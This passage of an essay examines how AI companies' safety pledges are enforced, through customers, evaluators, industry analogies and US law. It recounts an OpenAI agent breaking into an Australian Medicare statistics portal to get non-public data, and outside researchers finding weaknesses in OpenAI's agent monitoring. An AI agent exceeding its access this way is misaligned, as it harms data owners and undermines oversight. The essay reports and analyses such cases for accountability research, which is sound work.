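Customers can leave more easily than employees, but they mostly see the finished product. A business that buys access to a model can't tell whether the developer tested it for the ability to copy itself. Customers do react when a dispute is public and easy to understand. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and OpenAI quickly signed its own agreement with the Pentagon. Sensor Tower, an analytics firm, estimated that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% in a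 day, TechCrunch reported, while Claude climbed to the top of Apple's chart of free apps. Within days, OpenAI added language against domestic surveillance of Americans to its agreement.

This is good evidence that customers can influence an AI lab, though employees and the press were also criticizing OpenAI. It is weaker evidence that customers enforce safety pledges, because Anthropic had dropped its pause pledge only days before its app reached the top of the chart. Customers apparently rewarded Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon and either didn't know or didn't mind that it had withdrawn the other promise.

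Investors may lose money when a company breaks a safety pledge, but they may also gain. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that Anthropic called for slower progress while preparing to sell shares to the public. According to KSL, some critics thought essays making such calls were meant partly to please investors. If so, the companies must believe investors value a reputation for caution. However, there is no well-documented case of investors making an AI laboratory keep a safety pledge.

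Officials can investigate a company or refuse to buy from it. Companies care about officials' disapproval largely because it may lead to lawsuits or new rules, which is a different motive from wanting to be trusted. Officials also often know only what the company tells them.

### How a breach comes to light

Outsiders can easily spot a broken promise when the evidence is in public documents. On the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* compared the company's current policy with the 2023 version and showed that Anthropic had dropped its promise to define the tests for each new safety level in advance. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to its published version history, which linked to a document marking the change.

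A reader with both documents could find that change, but comparing them would not show whether staff had followed the remaining rules. Outsiders depend heavily on what a company reports to learn about conduct inside it, as the Australian government discovered in 2026.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and messages released to parliament. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs.

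On 10 September, 29 days after that date, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at its address for public reports of security flaws. Staff noticed the email the following afternoon, but the prime minister's office learned of it only nine days after OpenAI sent it, so the government was slow too. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, 97 days after it happened.

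Albanese said the way OpenAI had notified the government was unacceptable, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). He announced an inquiry into whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australian agencies hadn't detected the breach themselves. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

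The first 54 days are partly excusable, because OpenAI had to find one incident among billions of runs. The next 29 are harder to defend, because it had already recorded the breach. But Australia might never have known if OpenAI had said nothing, so the chance of being caught, q, depended mostly on whether the company reported itself.

OpenAI also drew a public rebuke and an inquiry by reporting honestly, and it might have avoided both by staying silent. Suppose that a company faces a penalty of 10 for admitting an incident, and that outsiders have only a 5% chance of discovering one it hides. The penalty for being caught hiding an incident then has to exceed 200 before a company that cares only about penalties will report it. Officials who want companies to report incidents therefore need to treat concealment far more harshly than disclosure.

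### Letting outsiders in

In his September essay, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic, which would raise the chance of detecting broken commitments. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Altman said OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

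Anthropic and OpenAI had said that evaluators should control what they published. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, cited two people familiar with the negotiations that soon followed. They said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic said this didn't describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. The worry is legitimate, since details of how a company trains a model can be valuable to rivals, but the same details may be needed to judge whether the model is dangerous.

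On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had brought in six people from METR, an outside evaluator. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that they had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company as saying that staff may otherwise share information with METR as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks those redactions were justified.

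Anthropic therefore kept the main part of its promise within five weeks, though only METR has this access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic had earlier named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, and that Anthropic would pay for the evaluation directly. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

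OpenAI has done less. On 16 November it announced agreements with METR and three other research organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months, while Transluce's first assessment will last only six weeks. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. OpenAI acknowledged that this was narrower than the assessment METR had proposed.

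In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers said the assessors' access fell far short of Altman's promise. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

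Apollo did win some useful terms. OpenAI can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz also notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, though such checks were a main purpose of Amodei's proposal. Altman gave no deadline, so OpenAI could still keep its promise, but the November agreements didn't fulfil it.

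Staff may also hesitate to help the assessors. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October, and KSL quotes them as writing that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". OpenAI says the researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information. Mowshowitz thinks the dismissals, justified or not, may discourage others from talking to outsiders.

Evaluators also have to cope with an enormous amount of material. After the Hugging Face attack, outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

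METR has at least shown it will publish criticism of a company it works with. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. One problem was that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and questions METR thought too coarse. In October, METR described a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found new weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents.

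Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools, such as a requirement that companies fix the problems testers find. OpenAI's safety and security committee, whose members sit inside the company's governing structure, has more direct power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee twice formally requested delays to models and that nobody resisted, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's restructuring. The campaign welcomes this but questions how independent the oversight is, and notes that the public doesn't know when or why the delays occurred.

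### Chemical companies

AI pledges are too recent for much statistical research, but economists have studied voluntary promises in older industries. One of the best-known programmes, Responsible Care, began after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Chemical companies feared that the public would blame them all, so the main American trade association required every member to adopt a set of safety and environmental codes. At first the programme had no outside inspections and no explicit penalties.

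King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members using federal data on toxic releases from about 3,600 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They measured how much each facility polluted relative to others of its size and type. Dirtier companies were more likely to join, and after the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it requires.

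Members may have differed from other companies in ways the data didn't show. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tried to correct for this by using differences in regulatory pressure that affected whether a company joined. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

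The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. A likely reason is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and gets widely noticed, while slightly higher emissions do it little harm and are less visible. The programme seems to have worked where companies already had strong reasons to be careful.

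In the mid-2000s, the association began requiring outside auditors to certify members' management systems. This should have made the codes harder to ignore, but certifying a management system doesn't confirm that a company pollutes less. The effect of certification is also difficult to isolate because all members had to obtain it, so they can be compared only with companies that never joined.

Like the early members of Responsible Care, AI companies share a reputation and mostly face no penalty for breaking a pledge. Outsiders know even less about AI companies than they did about chemical companies, whose American plants had to report their toxic releases by law. But the earliest signatories of the White House pledges scored better than later ones, and most leading American developers signed, so we should not expect the worst AI companies to be the most eager to sign. There are also far fewer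 frontier AI developers than there were chemical companies, so each attracts more attention.

### Climate targets

Corporate emissions targets are closer to AI safety frameworks, because each company writes its own promise and reports its own progress. *Limited Accountability and Awareness of Corporate Emissions Target Outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined 1,041 companies whose targets came due in 2020. About 61% met their targets, 9% (88 companies) missed them, and the other 31% stopped reporting on them.

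Most companies that could be checked therefore kept their word, though the pandemic may have helped by reducing activity in 2020. But those that failed faced little penalty. The press covered only three of the 88 failures, and the researchers found no significant fall in share prices, environmental ratings or the tone of news coverage. Companies had received better coverage and ratings when they announced the targets. In the terms of the repeated game, they gained trust at the start and lost almost none by failing, so reputation can't explain why the successful companies met their targets.

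AI companies probably can't count on so little attention. Journalists and watchdog groups read their policies closely and have noticed changed promises within hours or weeks. But AI companies' promises are harder to check than emissions targets, which have a number and a date. Many safety pledges have neither, and outsiders may not notice if a company stops mentioning an internal practice. Those pledges may fail more like the 31% of emissions targets that disappeared than the 9% that companies visibly missed.

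### Programmes that did better

*Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy* (2003), a review by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, concluded that most voluntary programmes seemed to have met their targets. But it found evidence in only a few cases that the environment had improved much more than it would have anyway. Companies often promise what they already plan to do. AI companies did best on the White House pledges that also helped them sell products, so counting the promises they kept may overstate how much the pledges changed what they did.

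Some voluntary programmes have changed behaviour. ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management. A plant must pass an outside audit to be certified and further audits to stay certified. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied more than 3,000 American facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. Certified plants spent less time violating air pollution rules than comparable plants, even after the researchers accounted for the possibility that better-run plants were more likely to join. Other studies of the standard have found weaker effects or none.

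Unlike early members of Responsible Care, plants certified to ISO 14001 could lose a valuable certification if an auditor found a serious failing. Anthropic faces part of this risk, because METR can publish what it finds in its work there. But ISO 14001 auditors had a common standard to apply, and government inspectors also checked the plants' pollution. Neither METR nor OpenAI's assessors can yet certify a company against a standard that customers or insurers require.

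After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes regular visits by the institute's experts and a private meeting where chief executives learned each other's ratings. In 1987 the federal regulator shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then criticised the company's management in a letter to its board, and the top executives soon left.

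Rees's history has no comparison group, and the industry also had a powerful regulator, so he can't show how much the institute achieved on its own. Still, the institute's inspectors had expertise and access, and the executives judging a poorly rated company had good reason to care, because another accident anywhere could have closed all their plants. Amodei makes a similar argument when he writes that every AI company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. But AI companies don't yet behave as if one company's failure endangers them all. A nuclear operator gained little from another's failure, while an AI company may gain customers and take the lead when a rival has a setback.

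## When can a court enforce a company's safety pledge?

A court will rarely order an AI company to keep a published safety pledge, because the pledge usually isn't a contract. However, regulators, customers and investors can sue a company that misleads them about its safety practices. A company can make a promise more enforceable by writing it into a contract or its corporate structure.

### Why a published pledge is usually not a contract

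In American and English law, a contract needs an offer, an acceptance and consideration, which is whatever each side gives or promises in exchange. Its terms must also be definite enough for a court to tell whether someone has broken them.

A company can make a contract by publishing a promise to the public. In Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company (1893), an English company had advertised a £100 reward for anyone who caught influenza after using its inhaler as directed for two weeks. Louisa Carlill did so and fell ill, and the court awarded her the £100. She had accepted the company's offer by using the inhaler as directed. A safety framework does not require readers to do anything in return, so they do not accept an offer by reading it.

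The White House pledges of 2023 at least had an identified recipient, but the government gave the companies nothing specific in exchange. The pledges' verbs are also so vague that a judge would have little to enforce.

A company's right to amend its pledge is another obstacle to enforcement. Lawyers call a promise illusory if the promiser can withdraw it at will, because such a promise doesn't restrict what the promiser may do. Anthropic's 2023 policy was slightly firmer, since the company had to publish any change before it took effect. Even if that policy had been a contract, a court could have held Anthropic to the old version only until the company published a new one.

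Courts have been reluctant to treat company policies as contracts in other industries. After the attacks of September 2001, Northwest Airlines gave passenger records to NASA, the American space agency, despite a privacy policy on its website. Passengers sued for breach of contract. In Dyer v. Northwest Airlines (2004), a federal court dismissed the claim because broad statements of company policy don't generally create contracts. The court also noted that the passengers hadn't claimed to have read the policy.

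### When someone has relied on the promise

A person without a contract may still have a claim under promissory estoppel, a doctrine that makes someone liable for a promise that another person reasonably relied on. Under the usual American formulation, the promisor must have had reason to expect that the promise would lead someone to act or refrain from acting, the promise must have had that effect, and enforcing it must be the only way to avoid injustice. The court can limit the remedy to what justice requires.

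For example, in Grouse v. Group Health Plan (1981), a pharmacist accepted a job, resigned from his old one and turned down another offer. The new employer then withdrew its offer. The Minnesota Supreme Court allowed him damages for what he had given up, even though the employer could have lawfully dismissed him soon after he started.

An AI researcher who turned down a better-paid job because of a company's pause pledge might try a similar claim. Critics say Anthropic used its pledge to recruit people, which, if true, would help prove reliance. But the company would point to the amendment clause and argue that nobody could reasonably treat the pledge as permanent. If the researcher won, the court would probably award lost pay, which wouldn't make the company pause.

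Members of the public are in a weaker position because few have changed their plans or lost money because of a pledge, though it may make them feel safer. A government that postponed legislation because of a pledge has arguably relied on it more than anyone, but a court would be unlikely to award compensation for the delay, and the government can still legislate.

### Misleading customers

Most of the remaining claims are about deception. Only a customer, or someone suing on behalf of the government, can bring the two based on contracts. The table describes American law, which covers most of the leading developers.

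| Claim | Who can sue | What they must prove | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive practice (section 5 of the FTC Act) | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices | An order to stop; fines mainly for breaking that order |
| State consumer law | State attorneys general and, in many states, customers | Usually similar; customers often need to show a loss | Orders, fines, sometimes damages |
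| Securities fraud (Rule 10b-5) | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC); investors who traded the shares | An important misstatement, made knowingly or recklessly; investors must also prove reliance and a resulting loss | Damages for investors; fines for the SEC |
| Misleading share offering (section 11 of the Securities Act) | Investors who bought shares from that offering | An important misstatement or omission in the registration document; no need to prove that the company intended it | Damages |
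| Breach of a customer contract | The customer | A term, a breach and a resulting loss | Damages, or the right to end the contract |
| False Claims Act | The US government, or a whistleblower on its behalf | A knowingly false claim for payment, on a point that mattered to the government's decision to pay | Up to three times the government's loss, plus fines |

Section 5 of the FTC Act is the broadest of these laws. The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone, or that a particular customer believed the claim. It can treat a statement in a published policy like one in an advertisement. A company that says it tests every model before release, but doesn't, has made a false claim about its product. A statement that it "takes safety seriously" is usually too vague to be treated as deceptive.

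Facebook paid the best-known penalty for breaking a published promise. It had told users they could keep their information private, then made some of it public. The FTC accused it of deception in 2011, and Facebook accepted an order to stop misleading users but paid no fine. In 2019, after the FTC accused it of violating that order, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue, and to set up an independent privacy committee on its board.

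Facebook paid only the second time because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception under section 5. The commission also lost an important way of recovering customers' money when the Supreme Court decided AMG Capital Management v. FTC in 2021. In the earlier example, a laboratory would wait only if it faced a penalty of more than 18 on top of the trust it would lose. If it had a one in ten chance of having to pay, the penalty would need to exceed 180.

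A company can also avoid deceiving people by announcing that it has changed its promise. Nobody who read Anthropic's revised policy in February 2026 could think the old pause pledge still applied. But the FTC has set some limits on such changes. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, told customers it wouldn't rent out their personal details. It rented them out anyway, then rewrote its privacy policy to allow it. In 2004 the FTC called it unfair to apply the new policy to details customers had provided under the old one. Gateway settled and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

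That reasoning protects people who gave something in return for a promise. It would fit an AI company that loosened its rules on customer data better than one that loosened its rules for training future models, because the public hasn't given the company anything to ask for back.

State attorneys general can often seek fines for a first violation. On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled the public about ChatGPT's safety and put children at risk. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety* reports that the states want fines and court orders against misleading safety claims. OpenAI replied that it had introduced protections for younger users and would keep improving them.

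The states also want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless the company shows that the models are aligned with human values, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI*. Such an order would restrict OpenAI more than most of its own pledges do, but the states may have trouble persuading a judge to grant it because it goes far beyond correcting a false claim about a chatbot.

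Private plaintiffs in California once had more freedom to sue over misleading statements. In Kasky v. Nike (2002), an activist sued Nike for allegedly making false statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The California Supreme Court held that Nike's press releases and letters could count as commercial speech, which false advertising laws cover. Nike later settled for $1.5 million. In 2004, the state's voters restricted such lawsuits to people who had lost money or property.

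### The FTC and the White House Accord

Some commentators think section 5 could make the White House Accord of September 2026 enforceable. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports the argument that the FTC could punish the six signatories for breaking their promises because the promises were public. It sees this as a way to give a voluntary commitment some force without detailed regulations.

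The deception argument works best for promises that outsiders can check. If a company falsely announced that it had hired an external auditor, the FTC could call this deceptive, especially if business customers had chosen the company because of the audit. If the company instead admitted that it had missed its deadline for hiring one, it would have broken its promise but would hardly have deceived anyone.

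The Cato Institute asks who would decide whether a company's internal controls are "robust", and whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action. It also worries that the government has set no limits on the penalties officials might use, so they could punish a company they disliked for conduct they would excuse in one they liked.

The FTC was already investigating AI companies when they signed the Accord, so the inquiry can't have begun as a way of enforcing it. The agency started the inquiry in the summer, and Ruberry (2026) reported it the day after the signing in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*. The inquiry covers possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

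In mid-October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are similar to subpoenas. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives* reports that the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that each demand ran to 50 pages and covered promotional materials. The request for promotional materials suggests that the agency is comparing what the companies did with what they told the public.

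These demands are not findings of wrongdoing. As of 1 October, the FTC hadn't said whether it had found any violations or what action it might take (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

*Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports a separate lawsuit in which a coalition of advocacy groups alleges that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. This claim does not depend on whether the companies broke a promise.

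### Misleading investors

Securities law became more important for Anthropic when it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Investors who bought shares in the offering can sue if the registration document was misleading on an important point, without having to prove that Anthropic meant to mislead them.

Anthropic wrote its IPO filing defensively. Risks fill 93 of its 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company calls its aim of benefiting humanity its "Company Purpose", but warns, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). An investor who sued because Anthropic hadn't benefited humanity would probably lose. The threat of liability therefore makes companies more candid about danger, but also encourages them to promise less.

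On the day of the listing, Amodei made a bolder promise. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it takes to be confident that they are safe. He added that the company wouldn't bend to business or political pressure. Investors suing for fraud over that promise would generally have to show that he didn't mean it or knew of facts that made it misleading, not just that he later changed his mind. He also left Anthropic to judge when it is confident.

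To recover damages, investors must also have lost money. Suppose Anthropic secretly cut its safety tests and released a model sooner. If its shares fell when the news came out, investors might recover the loss. But if the model was so profitable that the shares rose anyway, investors would have little to claim, even if the company had put the public in danger.

The law also caps each investor's damages for a misleading share offering. If an investor paid more than the offering price, Section 11 measures the loss from the offering price. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, well above the offering price of $83. Someone who bought at $111.50 and saw the price fall to $90 would have lost $21.50 a share but could recover nothing under that section. If the price fell to $70,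 they could recover at most $13 a share.

Securities cases about safety often follow a disaster. In 2019 a dam belonging to Vale, a Brazilian mining company, collapsed and killed 270 people. The SEC accused Vale of misleading investors about the safety of its dams, including in its sustainability reports, and Vale paid $55.9 million in 2023 to settle. The case may encourage other mining companies to describe their dams honestly.

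### Promises built into the company

A company can make a commitment harder to abandon by changing who controls the company or what its directors must consider. Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware public benefit corporations. The directors of such a corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the corporation materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter.

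The law gives directors wide discretion over that balance, and only shareholders, not the public, can sue them for getting it wrong. In a private company, the shareholders suing must together hold at least 2% of the shares, but in a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. The Tech Portal valued Anthropic's outstanding shares at about $1.1 trillion at the offering price, so a 2% stake would have cost some $22 billion. Listing therefore made it far easier for ordinary investors to sue, but no easier to win, because a court will normally accept an informed and disinterested decision unless no person of sound judgement would have approved it.

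Anthropic has also given power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body of outsiders it had to consult before changing its 2023 policy. The five trustees can't profit from the share that gives them their votes. The Tech Portal reported that the Trust elects four of the company's seven directors, but *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News, says it elects only three directly. The Trust nominates another, who may hold the deciding vote, but it can't appoint or remove that director without the consent of a board committee that the founders are likely to control. Other shareholders elect the remaining three, and the seven founders have 50.1% of the votes.

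The Trust also can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO* points out. It would have to change the board and hope the new directors did so. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that its members look better suited to general governance than to AI safety.

According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI*, once most of Anthropic's founders leave and their special share disappears, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder. In Madison's terms, Anthropic is choosing a small and lasting body over a changeable one. The staggered terms insulate directors from shareholders who want more caution as well as those who want faster profits.

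OpenAI made more specific structural promises because it needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, not to oppose its restructuring. Both could challenge any misuse of its charitable assets because OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In October 2025, they agreed not to oppose the restructuring, which turned OpenAI's for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation.

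In return, OpenAI accepted conditions. The nonprofit keeps the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. On safety and security matters, those directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits. The nonprofit's safety and security committee can stop the release of a model. The committee's chair can't sit on the corporation's board but can observe its meetings. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general before making significant changes to its governance.

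These conditions come much closer to an enforceable bargain than a published framework does, because each side gave something, the terms are fairly definite, and two attorneys general have the authority and expertise to go to court. But the conditions mostly determine who decides and what they must consider. A committee that can stop a release can still choose not to, and the public depends on the attorneys general to notice and act if OpenAI breaks the agreement.

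### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, tried to hold it to its original promises. He first sued in a California state court in February 2024. His claims included breach of contract and promissory estoppel, based on what he called a founding agreement. He withdrew that lawsuit in June and filed a federal one in August.

At trial, Musk argued that OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, had breached a charitable trust by turning the nonprofit into a money-making business, and had unjustly enriched themselves. He accused Microsoft of helping them. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he wanted more than $130 billion for OpenAI's nonprofit arm, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and an end to the restructuring. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations came with no commitment that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit,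 that its mission hadn't changed, and that Musk had pushed for a for-profit company.

The court never decided whether Elon Musk or OpenAI was right. On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed his claims. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The three-year limit meant he could not bring the trust claim over harm before August 2021, and the jury found that he already knew about the conduct in question in 2021.

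Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* described an appeal in the summer, but in a different case, in which Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

Time limits are a problem when a company abandons a promise gradually. OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and restructured it in 2025, with several steps between. A donor may be unable to prove a breach at the first sign of change, but may miss the deadline by waiting for clear proof. Musk was an unusual plaintiff because he ran a competitor and could afford years of litigation. Most people who relied on OpenAI's founding promises gave it no money and would have had even less chance of bringing a case.

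### Safety terms in customer contracts

Customers can avoid many of these problems by putting a safety promise in a contract. A bank could require an AI company to test each new model before release and report security failures within three days, and could claim damages or end the contract if the company failed to do so. The public would benefit indirectly but usually couldn't enforce those terms, because courts let outsiders sue only if the parties meant to give them that right. The bank could also agree to drop the terms in return for a discount.

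Government suppliers can also be sued under the False Claims Act. Aerojet Rocketdyne, which makes rocket engines, paid $9 million in 2022 to settle a case that accused it of misrepresenting its compliance with cybersecurity requirements in federal contracts. A former employee brought the case and received $2.61 million of the settlement. An AI company that falsely certified to a federal customer that it protected its model weights could face a similar claim. Unlike with a published pledge, an insider would have a financial reason to expose the breach and could try to prove it in court.

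### Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon

Suppliers can also use a contract to restrict what a customer does. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how far such a restriction can bind a government customer. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. That July, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon.

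In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all but two restrictions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), quoting the later court opinion, describes these as bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

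On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. The government didn't accuse the company of breaking the contract. The Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in their work for the department. According to Thubron, in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*, Anthropic was reportedly the first American company to receive this kind of designation.

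Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes. In August, a federal district court in California set aside the supply chain risk designation made under one of them. That statute required a risk that "an adversary" would sabotage or subvert a system. The court held that a supplier enforcing its contract in good faith didn't fit that description, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. It also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

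On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The statute behind it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying they had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

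Safety advocates often recommend building limits into a model, because customers can ignore a contract more easily than they can get around a model's refusals. In this case, the court treated those refusals as part of the security risk. The CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling creates uncertainty for contractors. A supplier could lose government work for keeping its promise about how customers use its product.

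Neither court ordered Anthropic to provide Claude without its two limits, so it kept its promise but lost the Pentagon as a customer. It could afford to lose $200 million, which is less than 1% of the $33.2 billion in revenue it reported for the first nine months of 2026, though the ban on contractors may cost it more. A smaller company that depended on the Pentagon might have given in.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing by the full court, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*) predicted that the full court would probably hear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

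## What holds a government to its own promises?

A company that breaks a contract may have to answer to a court it doesn't control, but a government can change the law that the court applies. In 2011, the British Parliament passed the Fixed-term Parliaments Act, which set elections five years apart and generally required two-thirds of MPs to agree to an earlier one. In autumn 2019, Prime Minister Boris Johnson asked MPs for an early election three times and failed each time to get two-thirds. Parliament then passed a short law by ordinary majority, setting an election for 12 December. It repealed the 2011 Act in 2022.

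Courts in many countries can strike down legislation, but British courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament. Even courts with that power depend on the government to pay a judgment or carry out an order. A government's promise therefore lasts only if something else makes breaking it difficult or harmful to the government. Other institutions may have to consent to the change, lenders may refuse to lend again, or voters may punish the leader. A court may also award damages if the government has agreed to let people sue it.

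### Dividing the power to break a promise

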